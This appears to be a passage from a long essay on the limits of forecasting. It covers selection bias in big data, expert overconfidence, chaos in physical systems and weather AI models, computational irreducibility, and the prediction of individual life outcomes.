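Finally, the reasoner must change its beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. But when a language model reads a document, it produces a new probability from patterns it learned in training, and nothing guarantees that the probability moves by the right amount or even in the right direction.

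*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds an exception that applies even to ideal reasoners. The theorem assumes that a person's choice does not change the probabilities of the possible states of the world. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1984 that this assumption can fail when people respond to one another. A hostage who sees a kidnapper's face gains information without effort, but may be worse off because the kidnapper now has a reason not to release any witnesses. This matters little for forecasting next week's rain, which does not depend on what the forecaster learns.

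### When 2.3 million answers are worth 400

A common way to have a wrong model is to treat a selective record as a representative one. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the damage. If a survey records answers from a fraction *f* of a population, then

error of the survey's average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population, which is larger when people's answers differ more. The factor √((1 − *f*)/*f*) shrinks to zero as the survey approaches the whole population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. If a candidate's supporters are less willing to answer than other people, ρ is negative and the survey underestimates the candidate's support. The formula is an algebraic identity, so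 it holds however people came to be in the survey, as long as their recorded answers are true.

Meng used it to compare a large selective survey with a small random one. The random sample that would have the same average squared error contains about

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

people. From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. He then imagined a survey with this correlation that reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The formula gives (0.01/0.99) × (1/0.000025), which is about 404. The 2.3 million answers are worth no more than about 400 from people chosen at random who all respond truthfully.

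If half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95% of supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer a survey, the correlation between supporting the candidate and answering is about −0.005. The survey will find 47.5% support, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people typically misses by about the same amount. Persuading ten times as many people on each side to answer would improve the estimate only a little, since supporters would still make up 47.5% of respondents.

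The large survey also looks far more precise than it is. The usual formula gives 2.3 million answers a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a fortieth of the actual error. Someone who used only this margin would feel almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

He also shows that a large sample makes up for nonrandom selection only when it includes almost everybody. With a correlation of 0.05, answers from half the US electorate, about 115 million people, would be worth at most 400 random ones. By the same formula, answers from 80% would be worth about 1,600.

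An AI therefore can't count on the quantity of its data to make up for poor quality. The web is a self-selected sample of what people think, because some people post a great deal and others never do. A machine that read every public post about an election could collect hundreds of millions of opinions and still misjudge the result. It also couldn't calculate ρ from the posts alone, because they leave out the opinions of people who never posted.

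A well-informed machine would at least know about the problem, and could compare the posts with random surveys, official figures and earlier elections. Meng suggests learning the likely size of ρ from past elections, where the outcome reveals the error. But *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies his analysis to a poll for the 2024 presidential election, reports that the bias has persisted. Meng's formula is also about population averages, so it does not show that a machine with selective data must misjudge an individual event, such as a merger, for which it may have direct evidence.

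### Vaccination surveys and Google Flu Trends

The effect in a real survey can be even larger than in Meng's example. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of Covid-19 vaccination among American adults, using the number of first doses reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as the benchmark.

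A survey that recruited people through Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week, yet by mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos survey with about 1,000 responses per round was 4.2 points too high, and its 95% margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins of error were too narrow to show on a graph, but in April its estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

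Ipsos recruited its participants by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. The Facebook survey reached only Facebook users and did not correct for education. Even after its other corrections, it underrepresented people without a college degree by almost 20 percentage points, and the surveys found that these people were less likely to be vaccinated. But education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census survey corrected for it and was still badly wrong.

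A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that the Facebook survey was useful for other purposes, such as tracking trends and deciding which areas needed help. For allocating resources between places, it estimated that the survey was worth thousands or tens of thousands of answers a week. This is a fair point about the formula, since data that are poor for one question may be good for another. But the survey also got the trend wrong, since its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a correlation with the CDC's of only 0.31 in March, rising to 0.78 by May.

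The paradox also appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with about 25,000 responses, compared with 14% in one with about 2,700. But careful design doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records and found that 29 were off by more than chance could explain. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, so the small American survey may have been unusually accurate.

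Google Flu Trends failed for a different reason. From 2008, Google used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness, before the CDC had published its own count. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. The political scientist David Lazer and his co-authors, who studied the failure, reported that the system had overestimated the peak of that winter's flu by 130% and that its estimates had been far too high for three years.

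Google's engineers had tested 50 million search terms to see which best matched 1,152 past figures from the CDC. With so many terms and so few figures, drawn from only a few flu seasons, some terms were bound to match by coincidence. Searches for high-school basketball, for instance, rise in winter, as flu does. The engineers removed that term, but nobody could be sure of finding every other coincidence. B made the same mistake with the days of the week, on a much smaller scale. Google also kept changing its search engine, and suggested searches can change what people type even if no one is ill.

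Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, argue that the large errors were mostly avoidable. If Google had combined its estimates with the CDC's older figures and regularly recalibrated the result, the forecasts would have been substantially better than either source alone. The searches contained useful information, but forecasters needed the CDC's much smaller, reliable dataset to judge how far to trust them. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues add that such problems are not inherent to big data.

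Google Flu Trends was a computer model, so its failure applies more directly to other computer models than any study of people does. Developers now routinely test a model on data kept out of its training, which exposes many coincidental patterns. A model that passes can still fail if the world changes after the test, as it does when people begin to search differently.

### People who were given more information

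Experiments show what can happen when people who are far from ideal reasoners use genuine, relevant information.

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 clinical psychologists and psychology students a real man's case file, divided into four chronological parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour, and said how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20% correct. After the first part, they got 26% right and expected 33%. After the last part, they got 28% right and expected 53%. By then, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

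In Murphy's terms, the calibration error grew much faster than any gain in knowledge. If someone had stated the group's average confidence for every answer, the calibration error would have risen from about 0.005 to about 0.06. The experiment shows that people took a thicker file for better evidence, but the low accuracy may be due more to the file than to the psychologists, because nobody showed that an ideal reader could have worked out the answers from it.

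In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a similar study of eight expert handicappers, who predict how horses will finish in races. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, describes the design. Each expert saw a list of 88 facts that a racing chart gives about a horse, such as the weight it will carry and the days since its last race. He chose the 5 facts he would most like to have, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. The researchers then gave him information from 40 past races, with names and dates removed. He predicted the first five finishers in each race four times, once with each number of facts.

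On average, the experts were as accurate with five facts as with 40. As they received more facts, three became less accurate, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. With five facts their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy, so the additional facts made them overconfident. According to Slovic's account, quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), the experts also judged some races twice, and the more facts they had, the more often they changed their predictions the second time.

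Each expert had first chosen the five facts he thought most useful, so the remaining 35 were ones he thought less useful, and many probably overlapped with the first five. Even an ideal reasoner's accuracy should therefore have levelled off. The rise in confidence is harder to justify. The study also had only eight experts, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit from the extra facts.

The CIA chapter distinguishes information that only adds detail from information that corrects the value of an important variable or shows which variables matter. It argues that most of what analysts read is the first kind, which hardly improves their judgement, while the other kinds can improve it a great deal. The flu case fits this distinction, because more search data would not have helped but the CDC's figures would have.

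How much of this applies to machines depends on why people fail. A person can't weigh 40 facts at once, and the handicappers' inconsistency suggests that they attended to different ones each time. An ordinary statistical program can weigh all 40 the same way for every horse, and with records of enough races it could learn which ones matter. Slovic's finding that the handicappers' accuracy stayed flat is therefore poor evidence about such a program. It may be better evidence about a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. AI models can be overconfident too. The model that knew the most answers on the AA-Omniscience test still usually gave a wrong answer when it should have abstained. Experiments on AI forecasters are needed to find out whether extra material raises a model's confidence faster than its accuracy.

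### Tetlock's specialists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied whether specialist knowledge helps people forecast politics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected predictions from 284 experts. Most of the predictions were about whether something, such as a country's economic growth or a party's share of power, would rise, fall or stay roughly the same. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region or subject than experts from other fields were. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short summary of the facts, but worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock concluded that knowledge soon stops improving political forecasts, and that an attentive newspaper reader may do about as well as a leading specialist.

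Experts were also overconfident. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, which discusses some of Tetlock's earlier work, experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. In one experiment, Tetlock asked experts how they would react to newly discovered evidence and randomly varied which side it favoured. They looked hard for flaws only when the evidence contradicted their views. Someone who does this violates Good's assumption of sound updating, and can become more certain of a false theory by reading evenly balanced evidence.

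If specialists do badly mainly because they defend their theories, a machine with the same knowledge might do much better. It has no career to protect, although a model trained on specialists' writing may have absorbed their confidence along with their facts. But if a good newspaper already contains about all the useful information, a machine that has read every specialist journal will gain little from them. Tetlock's results alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The success of the simple rules shows that the experts could have been more accurate, but not how accurate their forecasts could have been.

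Weather forecasters, who also have specialist knowledge, show little overconfidence. They find out every day whether they were right, whereas a political expert may wait five years for an answer and then dispute what it means. A developer could train a machine on thousands of past political questions and correct it after each one, giving it more feedback than any specialist could get. But the machine could learn only from past events, and the next political crisis may not resemble them.

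## Physical systems that data cannot make predictable for long

Laplace took the solar system as his model of a predictable system, but even its forecasts fail if they extend far enough ahead. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. If astronomers are wrong by 15 metres about where the Earth is today, their forecast for ten million years from now will be off by 150 metres. Their forecast for a hundred million years from now will be off by 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the sun.

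The solar system is chaotic, which means that small differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average, even though the motion follows fixed laws. Suppose an initial error ε₀ grows to ε₀e^(λt) after time *t*, and ε is the largest error that a forecaster will tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

*T* = ln(ε/ε₀)/λ.

The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If ε is as large as the system's ordinary variation, *T* is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no more accurate than predicting the system's long-run average.

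The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the data's precision, so data that are ten times more precise extend it by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however precise the data already were. By contrast, the error of a clock that runs slightly fast grows in proportion to time, so a clock that is ten times more accurate can run ten times longer before it needs resetting.

Chaos limits a forecast only if the errors grow quickly enough to matter. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably more than 100,000 years. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault.

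### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Errors grow much faster in a game of pinball. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines a ball that bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two discs is 5 centimetres.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*, so it hits the disc at a slightly different point. In a head-on collision, the surface at that point is turned by an angle of *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by 2*d*/*R*. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disc, its path is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which is 5*d*. Off-centre collisions make the error grow faster. After *N* bounces, the error is at least 5ᴺ times its original size.

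If someone launches the ball with an error no larger than an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after eight bounces is only 0.04 millimetres. After 12 it is 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. A launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would make about three bounces predictable, and improving that accuracy a millionfold, to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine more.

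Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can fix the ball's position. Heninger puts this limit at the width of an atom, which is too large because the uncertainty principle has less effect on heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the limit near 10⁻¹⁷ metres. In practice, vibrating atoms in the ball and the discs would probably spoil the forecast well before quantum effects did. Even without those vibrations, a launch ten million times more precise than Heninger's would add only ten predictable bounces, for a total of about 22. Treating the ball as a quantum wave wouldn't help, because the wave would spread as fast as the error does and soon give only probabilities for places all over the table.

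### A ceiling on any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson conclude that no intelligence can make some predictions more accurate than a certain limit. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still can't measure anything perfectly, because it has to obey the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, the remaining error soon makes its forecast useless. Since planning depends on prediction, they add, greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in such systems. AI Impacts notes that people already play noughts and crosses perfectly and machines play chess far better than people do, but neither can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball.

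The claim about prediction is secure for simple systems like the three discs, where the growth of errors follows from the rules, but much less secure for the human brain. Tiny uncertainties in the motion of atoms would make a person unpredictable even to a superintelligence only if they grew through proteins, neurons and networks of neurons until they changed what the person did. If the disturbances average out at any of these levels, they won't make the person unpredictable.

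*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson's companion page, collects evidence of chaos at several of these levels. In experiments with flashing lights, retinal neurons respond the same way to every flash if there are fewer than nine a second. Above nine, the pattern repeats every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Electrical recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when errors double in less than half a second. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or only noise. No experiment has traced every step from atoms to behaviour.

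Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos is useful to the brain, because evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that the brain might use chaos to calculate probabilities. This is a hypothesis about how brains work, and it doesn't settle how predictable people are. Even if nobody could predict the exact state of a woman's brain one second ahead, her colleagues might still know that she will come to work tomorrow.

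### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The weather is the best-measured case, and it is less predictable than the formula suggests because small errors in the weather grow faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a storm system double in roughly three days, errors in a single cloud double much sooner, and errors in the eddies around the cloud sooner still. Each improvement in the data therefore gains less time than the one before, whereas in the pinball calculation each tenfold improvement adds the same number of bounces. If the first improvement gains eight days, the second four, the third two, and so on, the total gain will never reach 16 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has a finite limit of this kind, and many researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for it.

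The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. It also lists more recent estimates, which are somewhat longer.

| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the model of 1966 | about 14 days |
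| Starting errors ten times smaller than those of current forecasts | about 15 days outside the tropics |
| Nearly identical runs of detailed models, compared until they diverge | 17 days outside the tropics, over 20 within them |
| Average of many runs | about 23 days |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing, because an average of many forecast runs can still give some information about the weather when no single run is reliable.

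Traditional weather models solve equations for how air moves. AI models such as Google's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learn from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over a short step, often 6 to 24 hours, and repeat that step to forecast further ahead. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI models outperform the best traditional ones in forecasts up to ten days ahead. Once trained, AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than traditional ones.

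Many researchers had not expected past records alone to be enough to forecast the weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimate that this would take 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. It was correct for that method, but researchers found a better one. Neural networks learn a general rule, and can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another. This is a reason to distrust similar arguments that data can never be enough, unless they cover every possible method.

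AI models have so far improved weather forecasts mostly up to two weeks ahead. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the large-scale weather pattern stayed useful for 9.3 days. AI models also forecast extreme weather poorly when it is unlike anything in their training data.

### Do AI models miss the butterfly effect?

Fast forecasts make it easier to run experiments on the limit of predictability, but only if the models get the growth of errors right. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports a finding by Tobias Selz and George Craig that small errors grow much more slowly in AI models than in reality. Chen and colleagues looked for the same fault in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In most respects, the spread between forecasts grew realistically over thousands of kilometres. At about 400 kilometres, one model started with less than a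 tenth of the spread of a leading traditional model and should have caught up, but did not. The other three started with about as much spread as is possible at that scale, so the test could not show whether they reproduce rapid growth. The test also used only forecasts that began on a single day in June 2021.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse training data explains both why AI weather models miss the butterfly effect and why they forecast well. They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well, and its errors grew slowly. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. They argue that coarse data lets a model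 learn the average effect of small, fast motions without tracking each one.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with hourly steps. The extra detail may not be the only cause, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its errors more chances to build up. Good proved that an ideal reasoner cannot expect to do worse by seeing more detail, but these networks did worse with it.

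### Forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used the weather model GraphCast to test whether the right starting conditions would allow forecasts beyond two weeks. They ran a forecast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a given day, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. A longer version of the procedure, tried on 61 starting times, produced forecasts that stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill up to day 33.

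The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. The procedure also could not simply store the month of weather in the starting conditions, which had to reproduce that weather from less than 2% as many numbers.

But the procedure requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. In *30-day forecast?*, published in *Science*, Voosen (2025) reported that the forecasts had been tested only on past weather and that experts were cautious about the adjusted starting conditions. Similarly, someone who had filmed 30 bounces of a pinball could use a perfect simulator to work out a launch that reproduced them all, but still could not predict the next game.

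Some of Vonich and Hakim's results suggest that forecasters couldn't find the adjustments in advance. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so most of the benefit came from changes specific to each day. Numbers with about seven significant digits, more than any weather station records for temperature, were enough for two-week forecasts. Longer forecasts needed such fine adjustments that Vonich and Hakim switched to numbers with about 16 digits.

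The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the information, which put it at some disadvantage in this comparison.

Vonich and Hakim have a good reply to the objection that GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect. Their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, where any butterfly effect would be present. They argue that if small disturbances ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting conditions should have kept a forecast accurate for a month. Small errors may therefore affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. However, a tiny change at the start of a chaotic model makes a large difference later, so a search that uses the known outcome can find starting conditions that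 compensate for many later disturbances. The experiment is evidence that the two-week limit may be too short for large weather patterns, but it has not let anyone forecast further ahead.

### Averages outlast forecasts

Past the horizon, a forecaster still knows the climate. If it rains on 30% of days in a certain place and season, the best forecast for one of those days next year is 30%, and a larger archive can't improve it. The number of rainy days in the whole season is much easier to predict. If rain on one day were independent of rain on the next, a 90-day season would usually have between 23 and 31 rainy days.

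Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. They describe two exceptions, which are systems whose long-run pattern changes unpredictably and systems that can settle into any of several patterns, depending on how they start. AI models can reproduce many statistics of the climate simulations they learned from. But predicting the climate of a warmer world requires knowing how the climate responds when outside conditions change, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that in simplified tests, models that lacked some of the variables failed to show how a system responds to such changes.

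### Outcomes without a shortcut

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because the data are slightly wrong. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, described an obstacle that remains even when the data and the laws are perfect. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he studied rows of black and white cells in which each row determines the next. Under his rule 30, a cell takes the colour its left neighbour had in the previous row if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white in that row. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no apparent pattern.

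Anyone can know the rule and the starting row exactly, but the only known way to find the middle cell of the millionth row is essentially to work through the rows before it, which takes hundreds of billions of small calculations. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running every step. Rule 90 is reducible. It makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and a program can find any cell in its millionth row by comparing two binary numbers of about 20 digits.

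Wolfram inferred that rule 30 is irreducible because its output looks random and no one had found a shortcut. That is not a proof, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle a version of the question. Computer scientists have proved that some other computations have no large shortcut, so irreducible processes exist. Nobody knows how many of the events people want to forecast depend on such processes.

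Even when a process is irreducible, a forecaster can compute its steps faster than they happen. A computer can simulate a million years of the planets' motion in far less time than that. It could not do the same for every molecule in a room, because there are far more molecules than it could track. But a forecaster may not need to track the molecules if the question is only how warm the room will be. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible rules like Wolfram's become predictable when one asks only about blocks of cells and ignores some of the detail. Irreducibility is therefore a weak objection to predicting the particular things people ask about, though it is a strong objection to predicting everything.

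### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, but Heninger says this is consistent with his argument, because professionals avoid the part of the table where the ball moves chaotically. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

Critics answered that this reply concedes the argument. Heninger had written that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently, yet professional players do plan such strategies. The limit on predicting the ball therefore doesn't limit the score. The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting, is said to have remarked that people would control what they could not predict.

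Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after each bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre between nudges but never get much larger, so the ball could follow a planned path for hours. The player would need fresh measurements that supply at least log₂5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce, and an archive of every earlier game would not contain that information.

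According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires acting within the Lyapunov time and being able to counteract the disturbances that chaos amplifies. This would be practically impossible if the disturbances began with single atoms inside a person's brain. It may therefore be impossible to control a person completely, but a good salesman can influence people without complete control.

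A broader version of the objection applies the argument to people. If chaos is common and planning requires prediction, people shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they build cities and fly to the moon. A superintelligence would have little advantage only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Heninger and Johnson do not show that people have, and the success of AI weather models suggests that they haven't, since these models improved forecasts of a chaotic system that experts had studied for decades.

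AI Impacts thinks chaos may make a superintelligence's advantage smaller than people expect, but sees no proof that the advantage would be close to zero. It also grants that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system or make it irrelevant. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, partly because Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts responds that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma.

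Heninger and Johnson's argument therefore fails as a general limit on what an AI could achieve, but it holds for forecasts of chaotic events that nobody controls. An insurer who asks whether a hurricane will hit Miami on a particular day next September can't expect a much better answer than the historical frequency, adjusted for conditions such as sea temperature. The insurer can still use an AI to set premiums and decide which roofs to reinforce.

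## Predicting lives, popular success and people who react to forecasts

Physicists can calculate how quickly errors grow in a system whose laws they know. Nobody knows such laws for how a childhood unfolds or how popular a pop song becomes, so the only way to find out how predictable these outcomes are is to try to predict them.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt to predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Over nine years, researchers tested the children, visited their homes, and interviewed their parents, carers, teachers and eventually the children themselves. They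 collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, and social scientists have published more than 750 articles based on the study.

In 2017 the organisers invited other researchers to predict six things about the families when the child was 15. Two concerned the child (school grades and "grit", or perseverance), two the household (eviction and material hardship), and two the main carer (losing a job and taking part in job training). The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families, so that participants could train their models, and kept back the rest for scoring. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The score was

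*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes.

These figures represent very little improvement in the forecast for any one family. An *R*² of 0.2 shrinks the typical error in a child's predicted grades by only about 10%. For a yes-or-no outcome, *R*² is the share of Murphy's uncertainty term that the forecasts remove. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 21% of carers in the training data had lost a job. Forecasting 21% for every carer would give a Brier score of about 0.166, and an *R*² of 0.05 would lower it to 0.158.

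Salganik and colleagues also built a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, measured at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best submission and better than many others, so the remaining thousands of variables added little accuracy.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They all did well on most of the children and badly on the same few, mainly those with unusually high or low grades, so another clever method would probably not have solved the problem. The children's lives could still have been predictable, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, and errors caused by having too few examples would have affected them all. Sara McLanahan, one of the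 organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

### Forty families

Four years later, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) tried to find out, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They split prediction error into two parts. Let *x* be everything the data record about a child, *Y* the child's later grades, *m*(*x*) the average grades of all children with the same record, and *f*(*x*) the prediction. On average over children,

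(*Y* − *f*(*x*))² = (*Y* − *m*(*x*))² + (*f*(*x*) − *m*(*x*))².

Suppose two children have identical records and later earn grade averages of 2 and 3 on the American scale, where 4 is the best grade. Any method has to make the same prediction for both, and the best prediction is 2.5, which is wrong by half a point each time. This is the first part of the error. If the method instead predicts 2.9 because it has learned from too few cases, the difference of 0.4 produces the second part, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error. *As good as it gets?* (2024) uses the same idea to estimate the smallest error any method could achieve with a given dataset.

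Lundberg and colleagues call the first part irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for someone limited to those variables, and a better survey could reduce it.

To see where this error came from, they interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child had done much better or worse than the most accurate algorithm predicted. Some children's lives had changed after the last survey. Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, but he reported 1.75. During the term those grades came from, he attended an online school from the basement, where he also played video games. His mother put a stop to this, and his grades recovered.

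In other cases the relevant facts existed by age nine but the survey missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. She averaged 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. At nine, Hennessey told interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. The two physically fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but in the data she looked like any child who felt a little distant. She averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

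These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the outcomes were known. Many children keep up their grades after losing a parent. The families interviewed were chosen largely because the predictions had failed, so the interviews cannot show how much of the total error each cause produced. The boundary between the causes also depends on what data is available, because a father's medical records might have given some warning of his death.

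Records of more children would reduce only the learning error. More variables would reduce the first part, but would leave fewer children in each group to learn from. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that allowed only for their separate effects and those of each pair would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Leaving out variables wouldn't solve the problem, because a short list would be unlikely to include Lola's neighbour.

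Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect predictions of life outcomes in surveys of this kind to be poor as a rule. They allow for exceptions when the period is very short or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. They leave open how much better predictions from governments' own records would be, since these records cover many more people but may contain less useful information about each.

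### What larger records add

Denmark keeps such records on its entire population. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) represented each event, such as a diagnosis, a salary payment or a move to another town, as a short sentence of artificial words with a date and the person's age. They trained life2vec, a model built like a language model, on sequences of these events from 2008 to 2015, using registers that cover about six million people. They then used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years.

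After a correction for people who had emigrated or disappeared from the records, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was 11% better than the best of the other methods Savcisens and colleagues tried, which included actuarial life tables and older kinds of neural network. They contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge and conclude that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

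That is too generous, because the share of the variation that predictions explain is the square of the correlation, and 0.41 squared is about 0.17, slightly less than the best team's score for children's grades. The comparison is rough, since early death and grades are different outcomes and a yes-or-no prediction discards some of the information in the model's output. The accuracy that a correlation of 0.41 implies also depends on how common death was in the group. If half of the group had died and the model predicted death for half of them, it would be right about 70% of the time. If 1% had died and it predicted death for 1%, about 42 of every 100 people it picked out would have died. That would be much better than the 1 in 100 expected from picking people at random, and a doctor could use it to decide whom to examine. But the model would still be wrong about most of the people it picked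 out, and it would miss 58% of the deaths.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a later model that predicts diseases as well as death. The researchers trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and also tested it on 1.9 million Danes. It uses a person's past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to estimate their rate of developing each of more than 1,000 diseases.

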